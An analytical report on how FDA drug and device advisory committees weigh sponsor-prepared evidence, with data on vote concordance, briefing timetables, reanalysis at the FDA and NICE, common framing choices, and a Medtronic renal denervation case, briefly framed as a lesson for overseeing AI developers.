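# Sponsor-Prepared Evidence Before Drug and Device Advisory Committees, and What It Suggests for Overseeing AI

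## How drug and device advisory committees work

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medicines and medical devices companies may sell in the United States. When an application is difficult or controversial, the agency can refer it to an advisory committee, a panel of outside experts and lay representatives who discuss the evidence in public and give non-binding advice, usually by voting. The company applying for approval, called the sponsor, has normally paid for the trials. It writes one of the two documents that members receive beforehand, and it presents its case first, followed by the FDA's reviewers. Members therefore judge a product partly on evidence that the party with the most to gain has selected and arranged. AI developers are in a similar position when they present safety evidence about their own systems to the people who oversee them, and the FDA's committees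 have left a long public record of such hearings.

### Who takes part, and who votes

Most members are physicians, researchers and biostatisticians who do not work for the FDA. Committees also include consumer and patient representatives and an industry representative, who speaks for manufacturers in general rather than for the sponsor. The experts vote, and on drug committees the consumer and patient representatives usually do too. The industry representative does not vote and, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive, doesn't typically lead the discussion either. The FDA screens voting members for conflicts of interest, meaning financial or other ties that give them a stake in the outcome, but it can grant a waiver to a member who has one.

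The agency can add temporary voting members who know the disease being discussed at a particular meeting, and it relies on them a good deal. A hiring freeze stopped it from recruiting them for a cancer-drug session in May 2025. An agency insider described the result as "absolute chaos", according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* ("adcomm" is industry shorthand for these committees and their meetings).

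The industry seat has attracted more political attention than its power warrants. In April 2025 the FDA announced that it would keep employees of the companies it regulates off its committees wherever the law allowed. The change was always likely to have little effect because industry members had no vote and a 1997 law requires industry involvement, as BioSpace's *Banning Industry From FDA Adcomms Won’t ‘Move the Needle Much’* reported a week later.

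Legally, the committee only advises. The federal regulation, reproduced in FindLaw's *Purpose of proceedings before an advisory committee*, gives the Commissioner, the head of the FDA, "sole discretion" over what to do about any matter a committee has considered. The Commissioner also generally decides whether to call a committee, under the rules in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online edition of its regulations. The agency has complained of a "persistent misconception" that the recommendations bind it. Citeline's *US FDA Wants Advice About Advisory Committees* repeats the phrase with some irony, since the drug centre had by then almost stopped holding meetings. The FDA picks the cases, words the questions and decides what to do with the answers. Members have little control over any of this, which matters for the design of similar bodies.

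### A meeting day

Before the meeting, each member receives a briefing document (a written summary of the evidence) from the sponsor and normally another from the FDA. Some members may not read both. Lawrence (2026), in *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings*, quotes an anonymous senior FDA official who complained that panelists "do not do their homework".

The chair opens the meeting, and an FDA official reads a statement on members' conflicts of interest and waivers. The sponsor then presents an overview of its data, which companies rehearse heavily. Sydnexis, which was developing a treatment for short-sightedness, told Lawrence that it had spent millions on consultants, mock meetings and other preparations when the FDA called off a meeting planned for September 2025.

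FDA reviewers follow with their own analysis of the same results. At a July 30, 2026 meeting about RP1, a melanoma treatment from the company Replimune, for example, agency scientists argued that the sponsor had not clearly shown that the treatment worked and that one of its survival analyses was not "interpretable" (Gardner, 2026, *Replimune melanoma drug wins support of FDA panel*). Committee members question both sides. The open public hearing, in which patients, doctors and advocates may speak, usually comes next.

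After that the committee turns to the FDA's questions, some of which are for discussion only. When a question calls for a vote, members typically vote simultaneously by pressing a button, then say in turn how they voted and why. The RP1 committee voted 10–3 that the results of the main study were "evaluable and clinically meaningful". That vote did not cover whether the FDA should approve the drug. The agency later publishes minutes with the questions and the tallies. If the committee has confidential business, the chair closes that part of the meeting and holds it after the open part where practicable, under the Code of Federal Regulations (*21 C.F.R. Subpart B—Meeting Procedures*).

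### How device panels differ

A committee that reviews medical devices is usually called a panel. The general rules cover these panels except where a statute requires something else. The Code of Federal Regulations' *21 C.F.R. Subpart A—General Provisions* lists committees under the Medical Device Amendments of 1976 as an example of that exception. One consequence is that the consumer representative on a device panel is a nonvoting member.

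Drug committees often vote on one overall question, such as whether the evidence supports approval or whether the drug has a favourable balance of benefit and risk. The wording varies from meeting to meeting. Device panels usually take three votes, on whether the device is safe, whether it is effective, and whether its benefits outweigh its risks.

A panel on September 23, 2026 shows how separate votes can reveal disagreements that one overall vote would have hidden. It considered Galleri, a blood test from the company Grail that screens a single sample for many types of cancer. Kelly (2026) reported in *Grail multicancer detection test wins FDA advisers’ backing* that the members voted unanimously that the test is safe, 6–4 that it is effective, and 7–2 with one abstention that its probable benefits outweigh its risks. At least one member therefore voted that the benefits outweigh the risks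 without voting that the test is effective. Much of the debate was about people who test negative and might then skip the screening that guidelines recommend.

### What a vote is worth

The fullest count for drugs comes from Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*. They reviewed all 409 meetings that the FDA's human drug committees held from 2010 to 2021 and compared the majority vote, which they treated as the committee's recommendation, with what the FDA then did. At 82 of the meetings, members did not vote on any regulatory action. Excluding those meetings, ties, superseded votes and a few cases that did not fit left 298 votes. The FDA's action matched the vote in 262 cases, or 88%.

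New drugs made up most of these. Committees voted for approval of 149 and against 66, with four ties. What became of the drugs depends on when one looks:

| Committee's vote on a new drug | FDA approved within one year | FDA approved by November 30, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 127 of 149 (85%) | 142 of 147 (97%) |
| Against | 8 of 66 (12%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |

(The totals in the last column are smaller because Daval and colleagues left out eight early votes that a second vote on the same drug had replaced.)

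Nearly all drugs that receive a favourable vote are eventually approved. A third of those that receive a negative vote are also approved, but usually much later. Among approved drugs, the median wait was 74 days after a yes and 700 days after a no. A sponsor can produce new evidence in two years, so many of the late approvals were not cases of the FDA overruling its advisers. But the FDA seldom asked the advisers to assess the new evidence. Only eight new drugs came back for a second vote. The committee switched from no to yes on six of them, and the FDA approved all eight.

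The FDA has sometimes clearly overruled a committee. For selinexor, a treatment for the blood cancer multiple myeloma, members voted 8–5 to wait for results from another trial, but the FDA approved the drug without waiting. Brennan (2019), in *When FDA and Advisory Committees Disagree*, noted that such cases are the rarer kind of disagreement but get most of the attention.

People who quote the 88% figure tend to leave out the baseline. By November 2022 the FDA had approved 162 of the 207 new drugs in the comparison, so guessing "approved" every time would have been right for 78% of them. At the one-year mark, the same guess would have been right only 63% of the time, against 86% for the committees' votes. The votes therefore improve on guessing much more for early approval than for eventual approval, and the 88% figure alone understates how well they predict early approval.

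An earlier study seems to contradict this. *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang and colleagues, 2019) examined 376 voting meetings from 2008 to 2015, including a small number on devices, and found that the FDA departed from the advice 22% of the time. In three quarters of those cases, the agency was stricter than its advisers. Daval and colleagues found the reverse for new drugs, where 20 of 25 disagreements were approvals after a negative vote.

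Differences in length of follow-up explain most of the conflict, because the FDA can look cautious after one year and permissive after ten on much the same decisions. According to Daval and colleagues, the earlier research followed products for only one year. Their own data show the same lean towards strictness at one year, when 22 drugs were still unapproved after a yes vote and only 8 had been approved after a no vote. Brennan's breakdown of the earlier study also fits this explanation. Of the 62 decisions in which the FDA was stricter, 48 concerned new products, and 29 of those products later won approval.

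Zhang and colleagues also found that the FDA was more likely to depart from the advice when the committee was divided. It followed advice about safety measures, such as new warnings or withdrawals, much less reliably than advice about approvals. The FDA disagreed with the committee after 13 of the 27 meetings on safety measures, and in 12 of those 13 cases it had not taken the recommended step within a year. Audrey Zhang told Brennan that reducing each meeting to a single vote was a key limitation, because it misses members who voted one way but voiced hesitation.

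### Agreement and influence

These percentages don't show whether committees change the FDA's decisions. Daval and colleagues offer three explanations for the high agreement: the advisers may persuade the agency, they may predict what it was already going to do, or the agency may organise the meeting to get the answer it wants. A fourth possibility is that members and officials often reach the same view because they look at the same trials, especially when members have read the FDA reviewers' assessment before they vote.

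*Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* (Forrest, Lodge and colleagues, 2026) screened more than 10,000 records and found only 15 empirical studies of what, apart from clinical evidence, might sway approvals. Ten of the 15 used the speed of approval as a main outcome. The most consistent finding was close agreement between advisory committees and the FDA. Forrest and colleagues suggest that so few studies exist because influence on an agency is inherently hard to demonstrate.

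The most informative cases are probably those in which the agency made its view known before the vote. Two meetings on consecutive days in July 2026 are examples. On July 29 a committee considered deramiocel, a cell therapy from Capricor Therapeutics for heart disease in people with the muscle-wasting disorder Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The FDA had rejected it a year earlier, and the agency's scientists remained sceptical. Members voted 9–3 that the results did not amount to "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, as Fidler (2026) reported in *Capricor Duchenne cell therapy voted down by FDA panel*. In November the FDA rejected the therapy again. It accused Capricor of "serious data integrity violations", including breaches of blinding (concealing who receives the treatment) and changes to the statistical plan after the fact, as Wu (2026) reported in *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne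 cell therapy*. The committee's vote may not have affected the FDA's decision.

The next day's vote, on RP1, seems more likely to have influenced the FDA. The agency had turned RP1 down twice, and its reviewers still opposed it. Gardner (2026) reported in *Replimune rebounds to win FDA approval of melanoma drug* that the committee backed the sponsor and that one week later the agency granted accelerated approval, a faster route that rests on earlier evidence of benefit. But senior officials may already have wanted to approve the drug and needed support against their own reviewers. Some FDA staff told Lawrence that the agency had at times held unnecessary meetings to provide political cover.

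### How often the FDA asks

The FDA now consults its committees far less than it used to. Daval and colleagues counted 50 drug meetings in 2012 and 18 in each of 2020 and 2021. Craven (2022) reports in *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased* that the annual share of approved drugs that had gone before a committee fell from 59% to 6% over roughly the same decade. The drugs that still reach a committee are probably the harder cases, so the 2010–2021 percentages may not apply to a meeting today.

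The decline sharpened in 2025. Across all its committees the FDA held 14 meetings that year, Lawrence reports, after 38 in 2024. The investment bank Jefferies, whose figures BioSpace gives, counted only seven on drugs and found that the FDA went against three of the seven votes, compared with 16% of votes from 2020 to 2024. Seven is too few to establish a trend. (Jefferies also counts more narrowly than Daval and colleagues, with five drug meetings for 2020 against their 18, so the two series do not join up.)

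Some of the officials' reasons for the change were practical, since meetings are expensive and take time. In September 2025 the director of the FDA's drug centre said he wanted to move away from meetings on individual drugs (Al-Faruque, 2025, *This Week at FDA*). The agency also had less capacity to hold them. In April 2025 the health department had fired most of the staff who knew how to run the meetings, and three agency officials told Lawrence that the White House now had to approve new committee members, which career staff used to do. After July 2025 no committee considered a drug application until April 30, 2026, when the cancer advisers considered two from AstraZeneca. One consultant in BioSpace's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’* thought it was too early to call this a return.

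More meetings did follow. In June the vaccine advisers unanimously supported a flu vaccine from Moderna that the FDA had declined to review earlier in the year, according to Alvarado (2026), in *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel*. The deramiocel and RP1 meetings came in July and the Galleri panel in September. (The much-publicised July votes in favour of wider use of four peptides, which Fidler (2026), in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*, covered, did not concern a sponsor's application for approval and should not go into the same count.)

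On September 30 the FDA (2026) opened a nationwide drive to recruit expert voting members and consumer representatives for all committees with current or expected vacancies. Kyle Diamantas, who launched it, was then acting commissioner. *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) reported that Brenner took over the post in December and that some analysts expect the agency to go without a permanent head for the rest of President Trump's term. How much work the new members get will depend largely on who leads the agency.

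## Preparing the briefing documents and checking the sponsor's evidence

Committee members get the written evidence weeks before they meet, on a timetable set out in the FDA's *Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008), a guidance document for companies. Federal law requires agencies to publish whatever they give to an advisory committee, except trade secrets and other information exempt under freedom-of-information law, so most of the procedure in the guidance concerns what the public may see. The FDA says much less there about whether the sponsor's account is fair.

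### The timetable

| Business days before the meeting | What happens |
|---|---|
| About 55 | The FDA tells the sponsor that a committee will consider its product and explains the focus of the meeting |
| 42 | A sponsor that wants to keep some information confidential submits a complete version and a redacted one |
| 28 | The FDA gives its final decision on the redactions, after which the sponsor can add nothing new |
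| 22 | Every sponsor submits its final document |
| 21 to 14 | The FDA sends both sides' complete documents to the members, and sends its own document to the sponsor |
| 13 to 9 | The sponsor can object to the release of confidential information in the FDA's document |
| At least 2 full days | The FDA publishes both documents on its website |

A sponsor that is willing to publish its whole document can spend 33 of the 55 business days (about eleven weeks) writing it, but one that wants redactions has only 13, because the FDA needs time to resolve disagreements over them. The agency cites the extra writing time as a reason to produce a document that it can release in full.

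The FDA's guidance *Preparation and Public Availability of Information Given to Advisory Committee Members* (2008) is old but still seems to apply. The agency marks it "Final" on the guidance's page, and it was on the FDA's list, *Advisory Committee Guidance Documents*, in July 2026. The recent timing of public release also seems roughly in line with the guidance. Reporters could read FDA scientists' criticisms of the data on Moderna's flu vaccine by midday on Tuesday, June 16, 2026, two days before the meeting (Alvarado, 2026, *FDA staff scrutinizes evidence supporting Moderna's flu vaccine*). The earlier deadlines are harder to check from outside. None of the deadlines binds the FDA, since guidance only describes what the agency recommends and intends to do.

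Members receive complete copies of both briefing documents. The public versions leave out details such as manufacturing processes, product formulas and raw trial data, by which the FDA means complete sets of patient records. Summaries of results, trial protocols and statistical analyses are normally public. Members may not discuss the confidential parts in open session, so a member with doubts about manufacturing, for example, may have to wait for a closed session to raise them. Even members do not have the full evidence, because a complete briefing document is still a summary, and whoever wrote it chose what to include.

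The sponsor has to finish its briefing document before it receives the FDA's, so neither is a full reply to the other unless the two sides write a joint document. The sponsor then has roughly three or four weeks to prepare spoken answers to the FDA's criticisms, many of which it will probably know from earlier correspondence. An outside scientist has two days to examine either document.

### What happens if a sponsor misleads

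In the guidance, the FDA tells sponsors that misleading or promotional statements are "inappropriate" in a briefing document. Its examples are statements that go beyond a study's conclusions and speculation about clinical or commercial implications that the data do not support. But the agency also explains that "should" in its guidance means "recommended", and it sets no penalty for a slanted document.

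The FDA commits to reviewing the sponsor's briefing document for completeness and for information it cannot release, but it does not commit to reviewing it for accuracy or balance before committee members receive it. On its website, the FDA adds a disclaimer that the statements are the sponsor's and that the agency does not necessarily agree with them. It may also post a correction, but by then members could have had the uncorrected version for more than two weeks.

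The FDA is much firmer about lateness. If a sponsor submits its briefing document after the deadline, the agency does not intend to pass it on to the committee, and the committee will not consider it before the meeting. Lying to a federal agency is a crime, but a sponsor can mislead without lying by choosing which evidence to include and what to emphasize.

In practice, the FDA responds to misleading claims in its own briefing document. Before the July 2026 meeting on deramiocel, Capricor's cell therapy, the agency wrote that the treatment had missed its prespecified primary and secondary endpoints, the outcomes the company had said in advance it would use to judge the trial. Al-Faruque reports that Capricor disputed this. Committee members thus arrived with two incompatible accounts of whether the trial had succeeded, which is uncomfortable but better than having only one. This check depends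 on FDA reviewers spotting the problem and on members reading what they write.

### How sponsors prepare, and how much members read

An established industry supplies the consultants and mock meetings on which Sydnexis spent millions. One firm, 3D Communications, says it has prepared hundreds of drug, biotech and device companies over two decades. Its *FDA Advisory Committee Survival Manual*, available in the online library of RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, gives an idea of what clients pay for. The chapters include "Target the Audience", "Tell the Story", "Be Ready with Backup", "Get a Reality Check" and one on talking to investors.

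Steven Galson, who once ran the FDA's drug centre and later used the firm's services while at the drug company Amgen, argues in his foreword that a strong presentation and confident answers "may tip the scales toward approval". This is a customer's endorsement in a sales document, so it deserves little weight. His other observation is more interesting because it is less flattering to the trade. At the FDA he repeatedly saw sponsors claim more than their data supported, lose credibility and often lose a committee member's vote as a result. If he is right, committee members deter exaggeration more than the guidance does.

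3D Communications also surveys the committee members its clients need to persuade. Its *FDA Advisory Committee Member Practices and Preferences* surveyed about 2,500 current and former members on how they prepare for meetings. *FDA's Use of Advisory Committees* (2024), a later survey on how the FDA should run its committees, received more than 400 responses. A business that sells preparation has an interest in finding that preparation matters, so these surveys are weak evidence about members. They do show that a sponsor can hire people who have researched committee members' habits.

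There is little independent evidence on how much members read. Galson writes that they have "only days" for the sponsor's briefing book, while the timetable suggests a minimum of nearly three weeks. Both could be true, since members have other jobs and may not open the file until the final weekend. The anonymous official who told Lawrence that panelists neglect their homework was describing the same problem. In 1992, a National Academies report had already called members' available time the most important limit on the FDA's use of committees, and added that discussion at meetings was often "severely truncated".

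None of these people measured how much anyone read. Still, a hearing's organisers would be wise to assume that a few members will know the case mainly from the presentations, and at the FDA the sponsor presents first.

### How the FDA checks the data

The FDA can check the sponsor's summary against the underlying data. *EFSPI/PSI working group on data sharing*, a primer for academic researchers, explains that a company applying for approval must submit electronic records for each patient so that an FDA statistician can repeat the analysis. These records can contain thousands of data points for one patient. They typically come as "raw" datasets, which follow the forms that trial staff filled in, and "analysis-ready" datasets, which contain quantities the company has derived from the raw data, such as the date on which a patient's disease counted as having worsened.

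A physician, a statistician and a pharmacologist, among others, then write long reviews of the application. Turner (2004), in *A Taxpayer-Funded Clinical Trials Registry and Results Database*, describes how these reviews often include new analyses of the sponsor's raw data, using the methods in the original protocol. The company had to file this plan for the trial with the FDA before starting. Reviewers can therefore tell, as journal readers usually cannot, whether a headline result answers the question the trial was designed to answer or one thought of later. In *Correction/Clarification about FDA Review Documents*, Turner (2005) called this scrutiny arguably more rigorous than ordinary peer review at a journal.

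The painkiller celecoxib shows what the check can catch. A prominent journal article used six-month results to report that patients on celecoxib had less major bleeding than patients on comparable drugs, although the protocol had specified one year. When regulators analysed the one-year results, they could not confirm the benefit. *Supporting reanalysis and reuse of clinical trial data* (2026), which gives this example, also lists other choices that can change the size or even the direction of an effect without anyone falsifying a number: which outcome to use, which patients to count, and how to handle missing data.

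Turner concedes that reanalysis is limited because the data still come from the sponsor. A statistician can recalculate a result from patient records but cannot tell from the records alone whether a doctor knew which patients were receiving the treatment. In November, the FDA accused Capricor of this kind of failure, including breaches of blinding. The results may look normal, so investigators need to know how people ran the trial to establish that such a failure occurred.

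By contrast, Thomas Lang's *Sharing clinical trial data on patient level* (2014) described European approval decisions that rested on assessors' work without electronic patient-level data. Outsiders find such data even harder to get. *Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency* (2022) randomly sampled 62 main trials behind European approvals from 2017 to 2019 and tried to obtain the patient data to repeat the analyses, but received data for only 10. The FDA's power to demand the data is thus valuable, and a committee that had only the sponsor's document and its members' own expertise could not make up for the lack of it.

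### What an outside critique changes: the NICE comparison

It is hard to put a single number on how far FDA reanalysis shifts a sponsor's case, because each application turns on different outcomes. The United Kingdom offers something easier to count. Its National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises on whether the National Health Service should pay for a treatment. The company submits clinical evidence and an economic model, which together produce an estimate of cost-effectiveness:

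*extra cost of the new treatment ÷ extra health it provides*

Both are relative to the existing treatment. The usual unit of health is the quality-adjusted life-year (QALY), which equals one year of life in full health. A lower cost per QALY makes the product look like better value.

NICE then has an outside academic group examine the submission. NICE used to call this an evidence review group, but *Developing the guidance*, part of its current process manual, calls it an "external assessment group". The group has eight weeks, according to Kaltenthaler (2016). It sends the company questions early on, looks for weaknesses and gaps, and usually reruns the company's model with corrections or different assumptions. The committee receives both the submission and the critique.

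*The type and impact of Evidence Review Group (ERG) exploratory analyses* (Carroll, Kaltenthaler and Hill-McManus, 2017) covers 100 of these appraisals from 2009 to 2014. In 93 of them the academics produced at least one new estimate, and on average they produced more than eight. Of those 93 critiques, 35% corrected a plain error in the company's model, and 89% tested matters of judgement, where the company's assumption was defensible but another was also reasonable.

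A company's judgements can matter much more than its mistakes. In the appraisal of the lung-cancer drug pemetrexed, the academics found an arithmetic error that raised the company's estimate by £85, from £33,732 to £33,817 per QALY. When they made all their changes together, the estimate rose to £47,239. This is only an illustration, because Carroll and colleagues did not measure the effect of errors across the whole sample, but it suggests that a reviewer learns little by confirming a company's arithmetic.

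In appraisals with new estimates, Carroll and colleagues found that 72% of draft recommendations clearly reflected the academics' work, compared with 47% of final recommendations. Companies commonly submitted new analyses after an unfavourable draft, and some offered a discount, so the fall does not mean that committees changed their minds about the critique. Only 14 of the 81 drafts were favourable, sometimes with restrictions, but 72 of the 100 final decisions were.

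The company's estimate for rivaroxaban, a drug that prevents strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat, was £18,883 per QALY compared with the older drug warfarin. The academics ran 21 further analyses, with results up to £62,568, and the committee at first accepted that the true figure might be that high. It dropped this worst case only after the company did more and better work. It then settled on a range from £2,870 to £29,500 and accepted that the drug could be good value.

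More recent figures for cancer drugs come from Ball, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *Appraisals by Health Technology Assessment Agencies of Economic Evaluations*. They compared appraisals of the same 36 uses of cancer drugs in Britain, Canada and Australia. The British and Canadian agencies published averages that allow a before-and-after comparison:

| Average per product | Company's figure | After reanalysis |
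|---|---|---|
| NICE: health gain in QALYs | 1.17 | 0.68 |
| NICE: cost per QALY | US$66,000 | US$113,000 |
| Canada: health gain in QALYs | 1.30 | 0.78 |
| Canada: cost per QALY | US$110,000 | US$201,000 |

In both countries, reviewers cut the average health gain by about 40%. These averages exclude products whose figures the agencies kept confidential, which accounted for 42% of the QALY results at NICE. A larger Canadian comparison, *Comparing Manufacturer Submitted and Pan-Canadian Oncology Drug Review Reanalysed Incremental Cost-Effectiveness Ratios*, also found that companies' estimates were more optimistic than reviewers'. Across 73 uses of cancer drugs, companies' estimates averaged $134,241 per QALY, while reviewers' ranges ran on average from $166,382 to $365,018. Only 26% of the company estimates fell inside the reviewers' range for the same product.

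Company exaggeration may explain only part of these gaps. Reviewers' job is to find problems, and some deliberately test pessimistic scenarios. Companies may also start high because they expect to bargain over the price. Agencies also disagree with each other. Ball and colleagues found that the three agencies reached the same recommendation in only 39% of cases, though they judged the same products on much the same evidence. NICE supported 94% of the products, and the Australian committee supported 53%.

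An older study avoids some of this difficulty. NICE used to have academics build their own complete model instead of rerunning the company's. *Exploration of the difference in results of economic submissions* (Chauhan, Miners and Fischer, 2007) compared the two models in 32 appraisals from that period. Companies calculated a larger health gain than the academics in 72% of the comparisons, and a higher extra cost in only 25%.

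Their breakdown of the gap is more useful than its size. Companies tended to predict worse results than academics did for patients on the existing treatment, and the two groups also differed on how much the new one would cost. They did not differ significantly on how well patients would do on the new treatment, so a reviewer who concentrated on the claims made for the new product would have missed much of the problem. Chauhan and colleagues, who had far more time for this than a committee does, tried to trace the differences to particular assumptions but mostly gave up, because the models were so unlike each other and the reporting was poor.

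Companies report that the outside group carries a lot of weight. *Reviewing implementation in practice of the NICE Health Technology Evaluation Manual* (2025), from the ABPI, the British drug industry's trade association, covers 78 appraisals in which the committee's deciding estimate was clear. That estimate was closer to the academics' figure than to the company's in 59% of them, and the share rose from 55% in 2023/24 to 70% in 2024/25. The ABPI takes this as a sign that committees are becoming too averse to risk. The same numbers would appear if the academics were usually right, and the survey can't show which explanation is correct. Companies chose whether to take part, so the sample may also be skewed.

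One of the ABPI's complaints, about procedure, is easier to accept. Before the committee met, NICE used to schedule a discussion for the company, the academics and its own staff to resolve what issues they could. It now rarely does. Companies said these discussions resolved at least some key issues in 73% of cases. Companies have an interest in getting another hearing, but committee members also benefit when the two sides clear up misunderstandings before the meeting.

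The percentages do not apply to the FDA. An economic model projects costs and survival far beyond the end of a trial, which leaves more room for favourable assumptions than a trial result with a fixed endpoint. The FDA's reviewers also work for the body that makes the final decision, whereas NICE's critics are outside academics. The FDA's reviewers can still follow the NICE critics' practice of rerunning the applicant's analysis under other reasonable assumptions and showing the committee how much the result changes.

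### What a member can check in the time available

NICE's academics work as a team for eight weeks with access to the company's model. An FDA committee member has three or four weeks, works alone while holding another job, and sees mostly summaries, so a sensible member will not try to repeat the reviewers' work.

One quick check is to compare the headline result with the protocol, to see whether the company kept the outcome, time point and patient group it originally chose. That comparison would have exposed the celecoxib problem without any statistics. If the protocol is not in the briefing documents, a member can ask the FDA for it before the meeting. Another check is to read the two briefing documents side by side and mark every place where the numbers differ, which takes only hours and produces a good list of questions. The treatment given to the comparison group also deserves a close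 look, because of what Chauhan and colleagues found.

A committee member cannot recalculate results from patient records, judge whether the company classified each patient correctly when it prepared the data, or find out whether trial staff broke the blinding. The committee relies on the FDA for these checks, and relies on it more heavily when no member is a trial statistician. One respondent to 3D Communications' 2024 survey sensibly asked for at least one biostatistician with clinical-trial experience on every committee.

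The hardest material to check is anything the sponsor first presents at the meeting. The 2008 guidance covers written briefing materials, but a well-prepared sponsor also brings backup slides for the questions it expects. An analysis on one of those slides may be new to both the FDA's statisticians and the committee members. Before voting, a member can at least ask the statisticians which of the sponsor's results they have reproduced from the patient data and which they have only read.

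## How sponsors frame trial results, and what is known about the effect on votes

A result that the FDA's statisticians have reproduced can still mislead, because the sponsor decides how to present it. Framing means choosing what to report, in what form and against what comparison, in a way that changes the impression without stating anything false. Everyone who presents data does some of this. *Communicating Data Visually* (Smith, 2011) found that the average sponsor presentation at drug meetings in 2010 lasted 67 minutes and had 82 slides. Years of research do not fit into that, so the sponsor has to select what to show.

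### Eight choices and how to spot them

| Choice | How it can flatter a product | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint | The sponsor leads with an outcome that went well | The headline outcome is not the primary endpoint in the protocol |
| Comparator | The sponsor compares patients with their own earlier readings, or with a weak alternative | "From baseline", with no figure for the control group beside it |
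| Subgroup | The sponsor reports the patients who did best | A small group that the protocol did not name |
| Post hoc analysis | The sponsor tries several analyses after seeing the results and shows the best | "Exploratory", "additional" or "totality of the data" |
| Missing data | The sponsor fills in values for patients who left the trial | The number of patients changes between slides |
| Relative or absolute risk | Benefits appear as relative changes and harms as absolute ones | A percentage reduction without the starting risk |
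| Graph or table | A picture makes a small difference look large | A shortened axis, or no exact values |
| Presenting expert | An outside doctor lends a reputation to the company's case | A university title, with no mention of the speaker's work for the sponsor |

Each sign is only a reason to ask a question. A sponsor may report a secondary endpoint because doctors use it every day, or invite a professor to speak because she ran the trial.

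Subgroup and post hoc analyses deserve the most suspicion because running many tests makes a false positive likely. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as striking less than 5% of the time. By that standard, a useless product put through 20 independent tests has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one significant result. A committee member who sees only the successful test can't tell how many others the sponsor ran. The hearing on the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab focused largely on a post hoc analysis.

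In the research Smith reviews, tables generally work better for reading exact values, and graphs for seeing how two things are related. A poorly chosen display can hide a danger as well as exaggerate a benefit. Smith describes the engineers who feared that cold weather would cause the space shuttle Challenger's seals to fail in 1986. None of their charts showed temperature and the likelihood of failure together.

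### A worked example of relative and absolute risk

Suppose that a treatment reduces disease events, such as strokes, from 2.0% of patients to 1.5%, but raises serious harms from 1.0% to 1.3%.

| | Without treatment | With treatment | Relative change | Absolute change | Per 10,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease events | 2.0% | 1.5% | 25% fewer | 0.5 points fewer | 50 fewer |
| Serious harms | 1.0% | 1.3% | 30% more | 0.3 points more | 30 more |

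A sponsor can truthfully report "25% fewer events, 0.3 points more harm", and a critic can describe the same results as "0.5 points fewer events, 30% more harm". Someone who compares only the size of the numbers will think the benefit is about 80 times the harm in the sponsor's version, and the harm is 60 times the benefit in the critic's.

The counts per 10,000 show that 50 people avoid an event and 30 suffer a harm, so the treatment is worthwhile only if a typical harm is less than about 1.7 times as bad as a typical event. Committee members are there to make that medical judgement, but neither slogan shows that it is needed.

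The absolute benefit of a given relative reduction also depends on the patient's starting risk. If that risk were 20%, the same 25% reduction would prevent 500 events per 10,000 patients, ten times as many as in the example, while the harms might not change. A committee member can avoid most of these problems by asking for benefits and harms as counts, out of the same number of patients and over the same period.

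### A device: Medtronic's treatment for high blood pressure

On August 23, 2023, a device panel considered Medtronic's Symplicity Spyral, a catheter that doctors thread into the arteries of the kidneys. It delivers radiofrequency energy to the surrounding nerves to lower blood pressure, a procedure known as renal denervation. Medtronic had tested it in two randomised trials against a sham procedure, in which doctors took images of the arteries but did not treat the nerves. Patients had stopped taking blood-pressure drugs in one trial and kept taking them in the other. The primary endpoint in both trials was the change in 24-hour average systolic pressure (the upper number in a reading).

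The trial without drugs succeeded. In its summary for the panel, the FDA (2023) reported that after three months blood pressure had fallen by 3.9 mmHg more with the device than with the sham. In the trial with drugs, the difference after six months was only 0.03 mmHg. The plan required a probability above 97.5% that the device was better than the sham, but the result was 51%.

In *Symplicity Spyral™ Renal Denervation System to Treat Patients with Hypertension* (2023), Medtronic reported the failure on a slide titled "Primary Efficacy Endpoint Not Met". The next slide is titled "Consistent Reductions in SBP Observed with RDN" (SBP is systolic blood pressure, and RDN is renal denervation). The second title is accurate for the treated patients, whose pressure fell in every phase of the trial. In the larger, later phase, it fell by 5.9 mmHg in those patients and by 5.8 mmHg in patients who had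 the sham procedure.

The two sides also gave the panel different accounts of why the trial failed and how long the benefit lasts:

| | FDA summary | Medtronic main slides |
|---|---|---|
| Did extra drugs in the sham group hide a benefit? | On average the sham group added about an eighth of a dose more, and the groups' drug use did not differ significantly | In the later phase, 30% of sham patients increased their drugs, against 17% of treated patients |
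| Pilot phase of the trial with drugs | Significant advantage over sham at 6 and 24 months, but not at 12 or 36 | Results at 6 and 24 months |
| Trial without drugs, after 12 months | Pressure had fallen by 4.9 mmHg more in the sham group | No 12-month result |

The 12-month figure is not a fair test of the device, because patients could restart their drugs after three months, those in the sham group took somewhat more of them, and many sham patients later had the real procedure. Medtronic could reasonably have made these points, but instead it left the result off its main slides and told the panel that reductions were "sustained through 3 years". It based this claim largely on a registry, which follows treated patients without a control group. Of the 846 registry patients treated with this catheter, Medtronic had three-year office readings for 200 and 24-hour readings for 74.

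The pilot phase also shows how much missing data can matter. Thirteen sham patients had crossed over to the real procedure before the 36-month reading. Without them, the device's advantage was 6.1 mmHg, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.106). A published article by Mahfoud and colleagues instead filled the gaps with each patient's last reading before crossing over, which increased the advantage to 10.0 mmHg (p = 0.004). The FDA objected that these patients had high blood pressure when they crossed over, and that a lower reading tends to follow an unusually high one. Using the high reading could therefore make the sham group look worse than it was. Felix Mahfoud presented the long-term results to the panel, but Medtronic's main slides did not include this analysis.

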